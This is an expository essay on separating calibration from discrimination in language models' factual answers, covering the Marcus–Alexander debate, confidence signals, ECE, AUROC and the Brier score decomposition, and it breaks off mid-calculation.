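# Do larger language models know more, or only sound surer? Separating calibration from discrimination in factual question answering

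## What does it mean to say that better models only sound better?

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Newer models answer more factual questions correctly than older ones did, and they also write more fluently. Some critics think the fluency accounts for most of the apparent progress, and that newer models have mainly become better at producing text that resembles a right answer. Testing that view requires measuring how confident a model is in its answers and whether that confidence corresponds to their accuracy.

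In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Creole". In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that a version of GPT-3, a much larger successor, continued the same words with "Greek", followed by some remarks about good English and jobs in the cafés of Mykonos.

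GPT-3's correct answer about Mykonos is some evidence that it knew something GPT-2 did not. But GPT-2 already answered "Greek" when the place was Athens, and GPT-3, trained on more text, may only have learned that the names of Greek islands tend to appear near the word "Greek". The café jobs are invented, yet they read as smoothly as the true part. To tell whether GPT-3 knew more, we would want to ask it many more questions, including some where the familiar-sounding answer is wrong, and to compare the probability it gave to "Greek" with those it gave to "Turkish" and "Italian".

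### The claim and the 2022 exchange

Alexander reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and counted five to seven successes, depending on how strictly one marks. On six other prompts that an earlier GPT-3 had failed, the newer version got four clearly right. He concluded that making models larger fixes this sort of mistake, and that anyone who cites a particular mistake as proof of a missing ability should expect the next model to stop making it.

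Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the probability of a correct answer had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but disputed the reason. Marcus argued that the newer models had "larger and larger sets of data about how human beings use word sequences", which helps a pattern-matcher without giving it any understanding of the world. Marcus called the result "richer parroting of larger corpora" and saw "zero qualitative change".

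Alexander quoted that argument in a second post on Astral Codex Ten and answered it by pointing to scale, meaning the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers set during training) and the amount of text and computation used to train it. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander argued that if the smaller model fails often and the larger one fails less, their failures are poor evidence that a still larger model must fail. Alexander also questioned the line between matching patterns and modelling the world, giving close to even odds that shallow patterns build up into deeper ones until some amount to a world-model, in people as well as in machines.

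In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected to the word "proof". He argued that the failures were evidence for trying other approaches, and that plenty of other researchers doubted scale would be enough. He named Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine text by probability without understanding it.

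In the first reply, Marcus passed on his collaborator Ernest Davis's point that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong. The new model could only match or beat the old one on those prompts, so the test could not detect questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. On the full list of questions, Davis found a much smaller gain, with some answers getting worse.

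Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) take the claim further than Marcus did. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they describe text generation as a random walk over words, in which true and false continuations come from the same distribution and nothing inside the model marks the difference. They argue that scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity", and that adding tools such as document search makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They allow that a model's output is accurate when the probabilities happen to line up with the facts, but if the two line up more often as models grow, it is no longer fair to describe this as a coincidence.

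The claim that better models only sound better is false if it covers everything language models do. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results on open problems, many of them with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Later that month OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* added, among other results, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. This proof also has a Lean version. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Good prose has no effect on such a check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and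 the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero is a legal statement in Lean and looks right at a glance, but it is false and no proof of it will compile. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem, but the computer checks the proof. The claim remains open for recall of facts, because nobody can derive the birthplace of a minor composer from axioms, and no program can certify the answer from the text alone.

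### Where a model's confidence comes from

Researchers need a numerical measure of a model's confidence to test whether it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and there are several they could use.

The most obvious way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. A prompt requests an answer and a percentage, and the model writes "Canberra, 90%". The percentage is also generated text, so it depends on what the model has learned about how people write percentages. It also depends on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which includes training on human ratings and on checked answers. Some researchers ask for words such as "fairly sure" instead of a percentage.

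Another candidate measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Four tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.66, so long answers get low probabilities merely because they are long. Researchers often correct for this by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens, which in this example gives 0.9. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal built into how the model works, whereas the others have to be elicited or interpreted. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that this is an advantage because token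 probabilities don't depend on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty.

The drawback is that a token probability measures how likely the text is, which may differ from how likely it is to be true. Given another of Marcus's prompts, "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", both GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". Most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English, but as Alexander noted, native English speakers rarely tell one another that they are fluent in it, so "Spanish" is a good guess about the text. When Alexander reworded the prompt to ask for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 gave English. A variant known as P(True) is meant to avoid this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "True".

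Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often it gives each answer. If seven of the ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This takes ten times the computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence of 1.0. Researchers can also train a small classifier to estimate confidence from the model's internal states.

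These signals can give very different results for the same model. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), the percentages that a Llama model stated were almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A right answer had the higher percentage in 51% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Agreement among samples reached 73% and P(True) 67%. The sampling method also changed some of the answers, raising accuracy from 58% to 62%, so the methods were not compared on exactly the same answers. Anyone who looked only at the stated percentages would have concluded that this model gave no indication of when it was wrong.

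*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the same three signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Agreement among samples had the highest rank correlation with being right, 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence did best when the test was to count errors among the most confident answers. With only 50 questions, all of these differences are within the margins of error. On competition mathematics, stated confidence was close to meaningless. The researchers could extract a figure in only 3 of 50 cases, and it averaged 92% on problems that the model nearly always got wrong.

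So a sentence like "larger models are better calibrated" is incomplete until it names the signal.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, eighty of them should be correct. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. To calculate it, the answers are sorted into groups of similar confidence, commonly ten equal bands. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups given more weight. Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives 80% confidence to ten of them and gets six right, a gap of 20 points. It gives 50% confidence to the other ten and gets five right, a gap of zero. The ECE is 10 points, or 0.10.

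Discrimination is the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers have 70% and 60%, there are six pairs to compare. The right answer has higher confidence in four pairs, equal confidence in one and lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

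*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) explains that ECE treats a score as a probability of being right, while AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but may make calibration much worse.

A model can therefore score perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Imagine two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is a perfect zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same case as a warning. The second attaches 95% to all its right answers and 85% to all its wrong ones. Its ECE is a poor 0.37, but its AUROC is a perfect 1.0. A user who learned to read "85%" as "wrong" could rely on it entirely. Relabelling can't help with the first model, because its confidence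 is the same for every answer. This is why discrimination matters more when the question is what a model knows.

Real models show a milder version of this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered the prediction that agreement among samples would be better calibrated than a reading of internal states, and that stated confidence would come last. The prediction failed. All three had an ECE of about 0.04, with no detectable difference between them. But agreement had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the component of a probability score that rewards giving different confidence to cases that turn out differently. The pooled ECE figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, a reader who saw only those figures would have called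 the signals equivalent.

### Three readings of the claim

"Better models only sound better" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

**Wrong answers become more convincing to people.** If this is what happens, readers get worse at discrimination, so they trust false answers nearly as much as true ones. The model's own confidence could improve in both calibration and discrimination while readers, who seldom see it, are fooled more often. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that over three rounds of evaluation, people became less able to spot a chatbot's errors as its answers grew more plausible and fluent. This supports the idea that fluency makes errors harder to spot, but it doesn't show that each new model misleads people more. Training on human ratings is one obvious way that could happen.

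Even if this reading is true, users may still end up with fewer false beliefs. Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions wrong and readers accept 40% of the wrong answers, which leaves them with 16 false beliefs. If a newer model answers only 10 wrong, readers end up with 7 false beliefs, even if they have become much worse at spotting errors and accept 70% of the wrong answers.

**Confidence figures improve without separating true answers from false ones any better.** On this reading, ECE falls as models grow, while AUROC stays flat. A model could achieve this by learning roughly how often it is right on a given type of question and attaching that figure to every answer of that type. This would be a real but modest accomplishment, because the figure wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a type. If AUROC also rises with model size, this reading is wrong.

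**Models learn what true statements sound like, but cannot tell them from equally plausible false ones.** This is the closest of the three readings to what Marcus and Quattrociocchi and colleagues have in mind, and it is the hardest to test. Surface plausibility is how right an answer seems from its wording and familiarity, whether or not it is true. In ordinary text, true statements tend to be more plausible than false ones, so a model that judged by plausibility alone would get a respectable AUROC on an ordinary quiz, and a higher one as it got better at judging plausibility. It could also be well calibrated. If 70% of the statements at a given level of plausibility are true, then 70% is the correct confidence for a model that has only plausibility to go on.

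The prediction can be tested only where plausibility and truth differ. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" sounds about as plausible as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and to many people more so. Over a set of such pairs, a model that judges only plausibility should have an AUROC near 0.5 however large it is, and below 0.5 if the false statements are the more familiar ones, as in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Alexander's view, that pattern-matching deepens into something like a model of the world, implies that AUROC on such pairs should rise with scale, whereas "zero qualitative change" suggests that it should not.

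Reading a model's answers one at a time cannot show whether it knows more or only sounds better. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which argues against the parrot view, concedes that plausible output looks the same whether surface statistics or a grasp of meaning produced it. The test has to hold plausibility fixed, which is awkward in practice because someone must first measure it. Human ratings are slow to collect. A small language model's probabilities take little time or compute to obtain, but if a researcher keeps only the pairs that the small model cannot separate, that model scores 0.5 by construction, and almost any other model with some knowledge of the subject will look like an improvement. Davis found the same problem in Alexander's six prompts.

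## How does a proper scoring rule split into calibration and discrimination?

ECE measures only the calibration of a confidence signal, and AUROC measures only its discrimination. A proper scoring rule gives a single penalty that depends on both, and this penalty splits algebraically into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to discrimination. Weather forecasters did most of this work, long before it was applied to language models.

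### Why honest reporting is optimal

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to say something other than what they believed. Under other grading systems, a forecaster could end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's proposal was to square the difference between the stated probability and what happened. If x is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is (x − y)². For a language model's confidence in an answer, y is 1 when the answer is right. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the ones in common use today.)

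Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability q, but states x. The expected penalty is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q). The other part, (x − q)², is zero if x equals q and positive otherwise, so only stating the real belief minimizes the expected penalty. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

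Other sensible-looking penalties don't work this way. Using the absolute difference between x and y instead of the squared difference rewards people for claiming certainty. Someone who is 70% sure then expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the ordinary error rate as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. The error rate counts a mistake whenever the stated probability falls on the wrong side of one half. A forecaster who is 70% sure therefore has the same expected penalty whether they report 51%, 70% or 99%, and has no reason to be careful about the figure.

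### Murphy's split

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the split of the Brier score in 1973. His derivation was long, but Siegert found a much shorter one in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The version below is shorter still because it reuses the identity from the last algebra section.

Start by grouping the answers by their stated confidence. Take one group, with confidence x, and let f be the fraction of its answers that are right. Those answers have a penalty of (1 − x)² each and the wrong ones have x², so the mean penalty in the group is

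f(1 − x)² + (1 − f)x² = (x − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the same equation as before, with the observed frequency f in place of the belief q. Averaging over all the answers, so that larger groups count for more, gives

Brier score = average of (x − f)² + average of f(1 − f).

The average of (x − f)² is the miscalibration term. It is zero when every stated confidence matches the frequency in its group.

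The average of f(1 − f) needs one more step. Let p be the base rate, the fraction right over the whole set. The average of f is p, and the average of f² is larger than p² by the variance of f, which is the average of (f − p)². So

average of f(1 − f) = p(1 − p) − average of (f − p)².

Here p(1 − p) is the uncertainty term and the average of (f − p)² is the resolution. Putting everything together,

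Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution has a minus sign because it lowers the penalty. In older papers, "reliability" means the miscalibration term, so a forecast with high reliability is poorly calibrated.

Siegert also shows that the terms are differences between three Brier scores: the score of the forecasts as issued, the score they would have had if each stated confidence had been replaced by the frequency f in its group, and the score for stating the base rate every time. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the frequencies replace the stated confidences, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate.

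In these terms, the claim that newer models only sound better could mean that miscalibration falls from one model to the next while resolution stays the same.

### Two forecasters

Two forecasters assign a probability of being right to each of 100 answers, 70 of which are right. Forecaster A gives every answer 0.70. Forecaster B gives 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.50 to the other 40, of which 16 are right.

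A's confidence matches the base rate exactly, so A has no miscalibration. It also has no resolution, because all its answers are in one group. B is overconfident in both groups, by 5 points among the 60 answers and by 10 points among the 40, so its miscalibration term is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0055. The frequencies in B's groups are 0.90 and 0.40, against a base rate of 0.70, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.06.

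| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 |
| Miscalibration term | 0 | 0.0055 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1555 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

B's AUROC comes from the 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the two tie in 708. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

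A has the better ECE, but B's figures are more useful to someone who can act on only 60 of the answers. A's figures give no basis for choosing, so about 18 of the 60 will be wrong. The 60 answers that B marked 0.95 contain 6 errors. B's miscalibration is also easy to correct. Anyone who has seen B's record can replace 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.50 with 0.40, which brings the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.15.

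In 1950, Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. He warned that good calibration, meaning a good match between stated and observed probabilities, is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories.

### Other proper scores

The Brier score is only one strictly proper rule, and the split does not depend on its use of squared error. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg derived a similar split in 1982 for any proper score of a yes-or-no event. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2018) extended it to events with any finite number of outcomes.

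Let s(x, f) be the expected penalty when a forecaster states probability x for an event that happens with frequency f. The expected penalty for stating the correct frequency is e(f) = s(f, f), which Bröcker calls the entropy. The divergence, d(x, f) = s(x, f) − e(f), is the extra expected penalty for stating x instead of f. If the rule is strictly proper, the divergence is positive unless x equals f.

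By definition, the mean penalty in a group is d(x, f) + e(f). Now imagine a forecaster who states the base rate p every time. The mean penalty for that forecaster in each group is s(p, f), which is a straight-line function of f, so its average over the groups is simply s(p, p), or e(p). It follows that the average of e(f) is e(p) minus the average of d(p, f), and so

score = average of d(x, f) − average of d(p, f) + e(p).

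These terms are again miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the Brier score, d(x, f) is (x − f)² and e(f) is f(1 − f), which recovers Murphy's formula.

The log score is the other widely used rule. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its entropy is Shannon's entropy, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Resolution becomes the mutual information between the confidence figure and whether the answer is right, which is how much one learns on average about an answer's correctness by seeing its confidence. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.6109, all of it uncertainty, and B scores 0.0204 − 0.1466 + 0.6109 = 0.4847. B again scores better, and its confidence figures provide about 0.21 bits of information per answer, out of the 0.88 bits needed to know for certain which answers are right.

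The two rules differ, however, on which of B's faults is worse. Under the Brier score, the penalty per answer for overstating 0.40 as 0.50 is four times the penalty for overstating 0.90 as 0.95. Under the log score, the penalties are almost the same, 0.020 and 0.021, because the log score penalizes a small gap more heavily when the stated probability is close to certainty.

The log score gives an infinite penalty to a wrong answer stated with complete certainty. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts from several agencies and found that those of the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite mean log score. The same forecasts had a slightly better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. When the log score is split, the miscalibration term is infinite, while the discrimination term is an ordinary 0.085. A language model that stated 100%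 confidence in a single wrong answer would also have an infinite mean log score, however well it did on the other questions.

Under any of these rules, scores are safely comparable only on the same set of questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that comparing scores across different sets confounds the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the cases. One reason is that the uncertainty term depends on the base rate, which differs from model to model when each is graded on its own answers.

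### Why recalibration cannot create discrimination

To recalibrate a model, researchers fit a function g to answers whose correctness they already know, then replace each later confidence x with g(x). Temperature scaling and Platt scaling, two common methods, both fit a smooth curve that is normally strictly increasing, so the adjustment doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that no strictly increasing adjustment can change how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

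If g is strictly increasing, then g(x) is greater than g(x′) exactly when x is greater than x′, and ties remain ties. AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence, or whether the two tie, so applying g to the confidences does not change it.

The same holds for the trade-off between coverage and error. Suppose a user accepts only answers whose confidence is at or above some threshold and checks the rest by hand. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually reduces coverage and, if confidence is informative, also reduces error. The accepted answers are always the top part of the ranking by confidence. A strictly increasing g doesn't alter the ranking, so by adjusting the threshold the user can still choose from the same sets of answers, with the same coverage and errors. For example,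 a user who accepted B's answers at 0.95 would accept them at 0.90 after recalibration, and would still get 60 answers with 6 errors.

Resolution is also unchanged, because each group contains the same answers and therefore has the same frequency f. More generally, a result of Bröcker implies that no function of a confidence signal, increasing or not, has more resolution than the signal itself under any strictly proper score. Anyone with the original figures can compute the adjusted ones, so the adjusted ones contain no extra information.

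Calibration supplies "semantics, not discrimination", as Shen puts it, but recalibration is still worth doing. It lets users read a model's "95%" as the probability that the answer is correct, instead of having to learn from experience how often such answers are right.

### How AUROC differs from resolution

AUROC and resolution both measure discrimination, and they usually, though not always, rise and fall together. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared a large group of competing forecasts and found that AUROC was strongly associated with the discrimination term of the Brier score but weakly associated with the score as a whole.

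Suppose B swaps its two confidence levels, giving 0.50 to the 60 mostly right answers and 0.95 to the 40 mostly wrong ones. AUROC drops from 0.79 to 0.21. Resolution remains 0.06 because Murphy's formula measures only how much the groups differ in accuracy, regardless of which group has the higher confidence. The miscalibration term rises to 0.217, bringing the Brier score to 0.367, much worse than A's. A researcher who reported only resolution would miss that B is more confident in the group of answers it more often gets wrong.

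AUROC also has a limitation, because it ignores how far apart the groups are in accuracy. Take a third forecaster, C, who sorts the same 100 answers into a group of 80 with 68 right and a group of 20 with only 2 right. C has the same AUROC as B but a resolution of 0.09 instead of 0.06, because C's smaller group is nearly all wrong. Someone who needs a short list of answers to throw out should prefer C, while someone who needs a set of answers with few errors should prefer B, whose top group has a 10% error rate against C's 15%.

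The base rate p also affects resolution, which can never exceed p(1 − p) and so must be small when almost every answer is right. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

Neither measure can replace the full score. The statistician David Hand has objected to AUROC as an overall measure of performance because its weighting of thresholds depends on the forecasts being evaluated, so two forecasters are in effect judged by different standards.

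### Estimating the terms from data

A and B each use only one or two confidence figures. In a real test, nearly every answer has a different confidence, because a token probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Applying Murphy's formula directly then gives meaningless results. When each group contains only one answer, f is either 0 or 1, and resolution equals p(1 − p), its highest possible value, even if the confidence figures are random.

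The usual remedy is binning, the same grouping of similar confidences that ECE uses. Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the frequency in a bin still differs from the true rate by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 70% confidence, it might get six right, or nine, and the average gap between confidence and frequency is about 11 points. A researcher with only ten answers in each bin would therefore mistake chance variation for substantial miscalibration.

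Chance differences between bins also get counted as resolution. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2018) simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts, using six possible confidence values and a forecaster whose true miscalibration and resolution were known. On average, the estimates were about 9% too high for miscalibration and about 11% too high for resolution. A correction by Christopher Ferro and Thomas Fricker removed most of both errors. Noise was a larger problem in the simulation, as the estimated miscalibration typically varied from one set to the next by about four times as much as the bias. Small differences between models on a few hundred questions therefore mean little without error bars.

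Researchers also have to choose the bins, and their choice can determine the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three binned terms also don't quite add up to the Brier score, because they are calculated as if each forecast were equal to the average of its bin.

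Their alternative is isotonic regression, which determines the bins from the data and has nothing to tune. It sorts the answers by confidence and starts with a separate group for each distinct confidence value. If a group has a higher frequency of right answers than the group with the next higher confidence, the method merges the two. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall as confidence rises. The final groups are the bins, and their frequencies are the recalibrated probabilities. Using these probabilities in Siegert's score differences gives terms that always add up exactly and are never negative, for any proper score. When the frequencies already rise with confidence, as they do for B, the terms are the same as Murphy's.

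The two methods differ when the frequency of correct answers doesn't rise steadily with confidence. Suppose a model answers 30 questions, ten each at confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and gets 8, 5 and 9 of them right. Isotonic regression merges the 0.6 and 0.7 groups, which together have 13 right out of 20. Resolution is 0.029 by Murphy's formula but 0.014 by the isotonic method, which treats the dip at 0.7 as chance. If the dip is real, the isotonic estimate loses some information. With only ten answers in each group, chance seems more likely.

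Merging also raises the AUROC in this example, from 0.56 to 0.64. This is consistent with the proof above because isotonic regression is not strictly increasing. It used data on which answers were right to turn two different figures into a tie. Merging also makes the signal coarser. In Shen's tests on small language models, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5 on average, which leaves a user with far fewer thresholds to choose from.

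The Niamey forecasts show why the split is useful. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, but its forecasts for Niamey had a Brier score of 0.266. That is worse than the 0.244 from stating the base rate every day, or the 0.234 from a simple forecast based on past rainfall. Yet the European system discriminated better than the simple forecast, with a discrimination term of 0.044 against 0.032. Its total score was poor because of a miscalibration term of 0.066, most of which recalibration could remove. These figures are rough because they come from only 86 days of data, and isotonic estimates have small-sample biases that statisticians are still working out.

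### When recalibration makes a model worse

Aiming only for low calibration error can do real damage. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examines a 2022 study in which Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers, which give a probability to each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck". Histogram binning was clearly the best method by their measure of calibration error. It sorts the probabilities for each label into bins and replaces them with the label's observed frequency in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas left out the usual last step of rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one, and they reported neither a proper score nor accuracy.

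Resin computed the miscalibration and discrimination terms for seven classifiers on two standard sets of images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, recalibration by binning cut the average miscalibration term from 0.063 to 0.009 (Brier scores and their terms are multiplied by 100 here). But the Brier score rose from 0.781 to 1.832, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.003, but the discrimination term also fell, from 0.702 to 0.128. The Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Binning had given the same probability to labels that the classifier had previously told apart. So although recalibration can't create discrimination, a method that merges different probabilities can easily destroy it.

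How much of the loss counts as discrimination depends on the definition of calibration. The figures above treat each label separately. Resin also tried a stricter definition, under which the whole set of probabilities must be right. The miscalibration term on CIFAR-10 then rises to 0.604 instead of falling to 0.009, and just over half of the extra penalty counts as miscalibration. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the method improved calibration at all. The total penalty is the same under both definitions, and it more than doubled.

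The best method in the comparison was smoothed isotonic regression with the rescaling step left in. Smoothing connects the flat steps of the isotonic fit with sloping lines, so that different predicted probabilities stay different. The method lowered the Brier score on CIFAR-10 from 0.781 to 0.764 with no loss of discrimination. The gain is small, as expected for classifiers that had little miscalibration to begin with.

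### Information that never reaches the confidence figure

The split describes a model's confidence signal, which may contain much less information than the model does. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example. In half of the cases, the event has a 90% chance of happening, and in the other half it has a 10% chance. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of case apart still says 50% every time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, so Murphy's formula assigns their entire Brier score of 0.25 to uncertainty.

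But the forecaster could have avoided most of that 0.25. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would have scored 0.09. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the other 0.16 the grouping term, the loss from giving the same figure to cases that the forecaster had the information to separate. Recalibration doesn't reduce this loss, because it only adjusts the reported figure, and the forecaster would have to report different figures for those cases.

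A and B could therefore be the same model, with A's figures coming from asking it for a percentage and B's from agreement among repeated samples. The grouping term for A, measured against what B's signal contains, is then 0.06, the same as B's resolution. The Llama model described earlier came close to this case. Low resolution in one signal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know which of its answers are wrong.

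The grouping term is hard to measure because it requires a good estimate of what the model could have reported. One option is to train a classifier on the model's internal states and see how much better it separates right answers from wrong ones than the model's reported confidence does. A weak classifier will miss some of the information, so the result is at best a lower limit on the grouping term. It is a lower limit only if researchers test the classifier on answers held out of its training.

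The name "uncertainty term" can also mislead. The term depends only on the base rate, though forecasters often describe it as the inherent difficulty of the problem. If 70% of a set of statements are true, the term is 0.21, whether the statements are about the capital of France or the birthplaces of minor composers. On factual questions, the whole term comes from information that somebody could have had, because a fact such as a composer's birthplace is already settled. With tomorrow's rain, some uncertainty would remain however much the forecaster knew.

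## Should a model be scored on the facts or on its own answers?

Resolution measures how well confidence separates cases that turn out differently, so it depends on what the researcher counts as a case. Psychologists faced this choice when they tested people's general knowledge. In an example from *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an experimenter can state that absinthe is a precious stone and ask how likely this is to be true. Or the experimenter can ask whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, let the person choose, and then ask how likely the choice is to be right. In the first test, everyone gives a probability for the same false statement. In the second, people give a probability for their own answer, which is right if they chose "liqueur" and wrong if they chose "precious stone".

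Researchers who test language models have the same two options. Fixed-statement scoring grades the probabilities that every model gives to the same set of statements or answer options, and its resolution measures how well those probabilities separate true from false. Own-answer scoring grades a model's confidence in its own answers, and its resolution measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets most answers wrong can still do well on own-answer resolution if it reports low confidence whenever it guesses, while a model that gets nearly every answer right scores zero if it reports the same confidence each time.

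The base rate also differs between the two methods. When models judge a fixed set of statements, the base rate is the share of statements that are true, which is the same for every model. When each model judges its own answers, the base rate is that model's accuracy, a, so the uncertainty term a(1 − a) changes from model to model.

### One example, scored both ways

Suppose two models answer the same four-option questions. Each always assigns 0.90 to its chosen option and 1/30 to each of the other three. The weaker model is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 80%. A constant 90% exaggerates a pattern seen in real models. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) found that most models' stated percentages were so concentrated that resolution was generally low.

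Own-answer scoring uses only the 0.90. The penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so the Brier scores are

weaker: 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49

stronger: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17.

Resolution is zero for both models because each gives all its answers 90% confidence. Miscalibration is (0.90 − 0.40)² = 0.25 for the weaker model and (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01 for the stronger one. The uncertainty terms are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The stronger model knows twice as many answers, but three quarters of its improvement in Brier score counts as better calibration and none of it as better discrimination. Its confidence is closer to its accuracy only because it is right more often, not because it became more careful about its confidence.

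Now score every option as a separate statement. One in four is true, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for both models. A quarter of the statements are chosen options, at 0.90, and the rest are unchosen, at 1/30. For the weaker model, 40% of the chosen options are true. In the other 60% of questions the true option is one of the three unchosen ones, so 20% of the unchosen options are true. For the stronger model, the figures are 80% and 6.7%. Resolution is then

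weaker: ¼ × (0.40 − 0.25)² + ¾ × (0.20 − 0.25)² = 0.0075

stronger: ¼ × (0.80 − 0.25)² + ¾ × (0.067 − 0.25)² = 0.101

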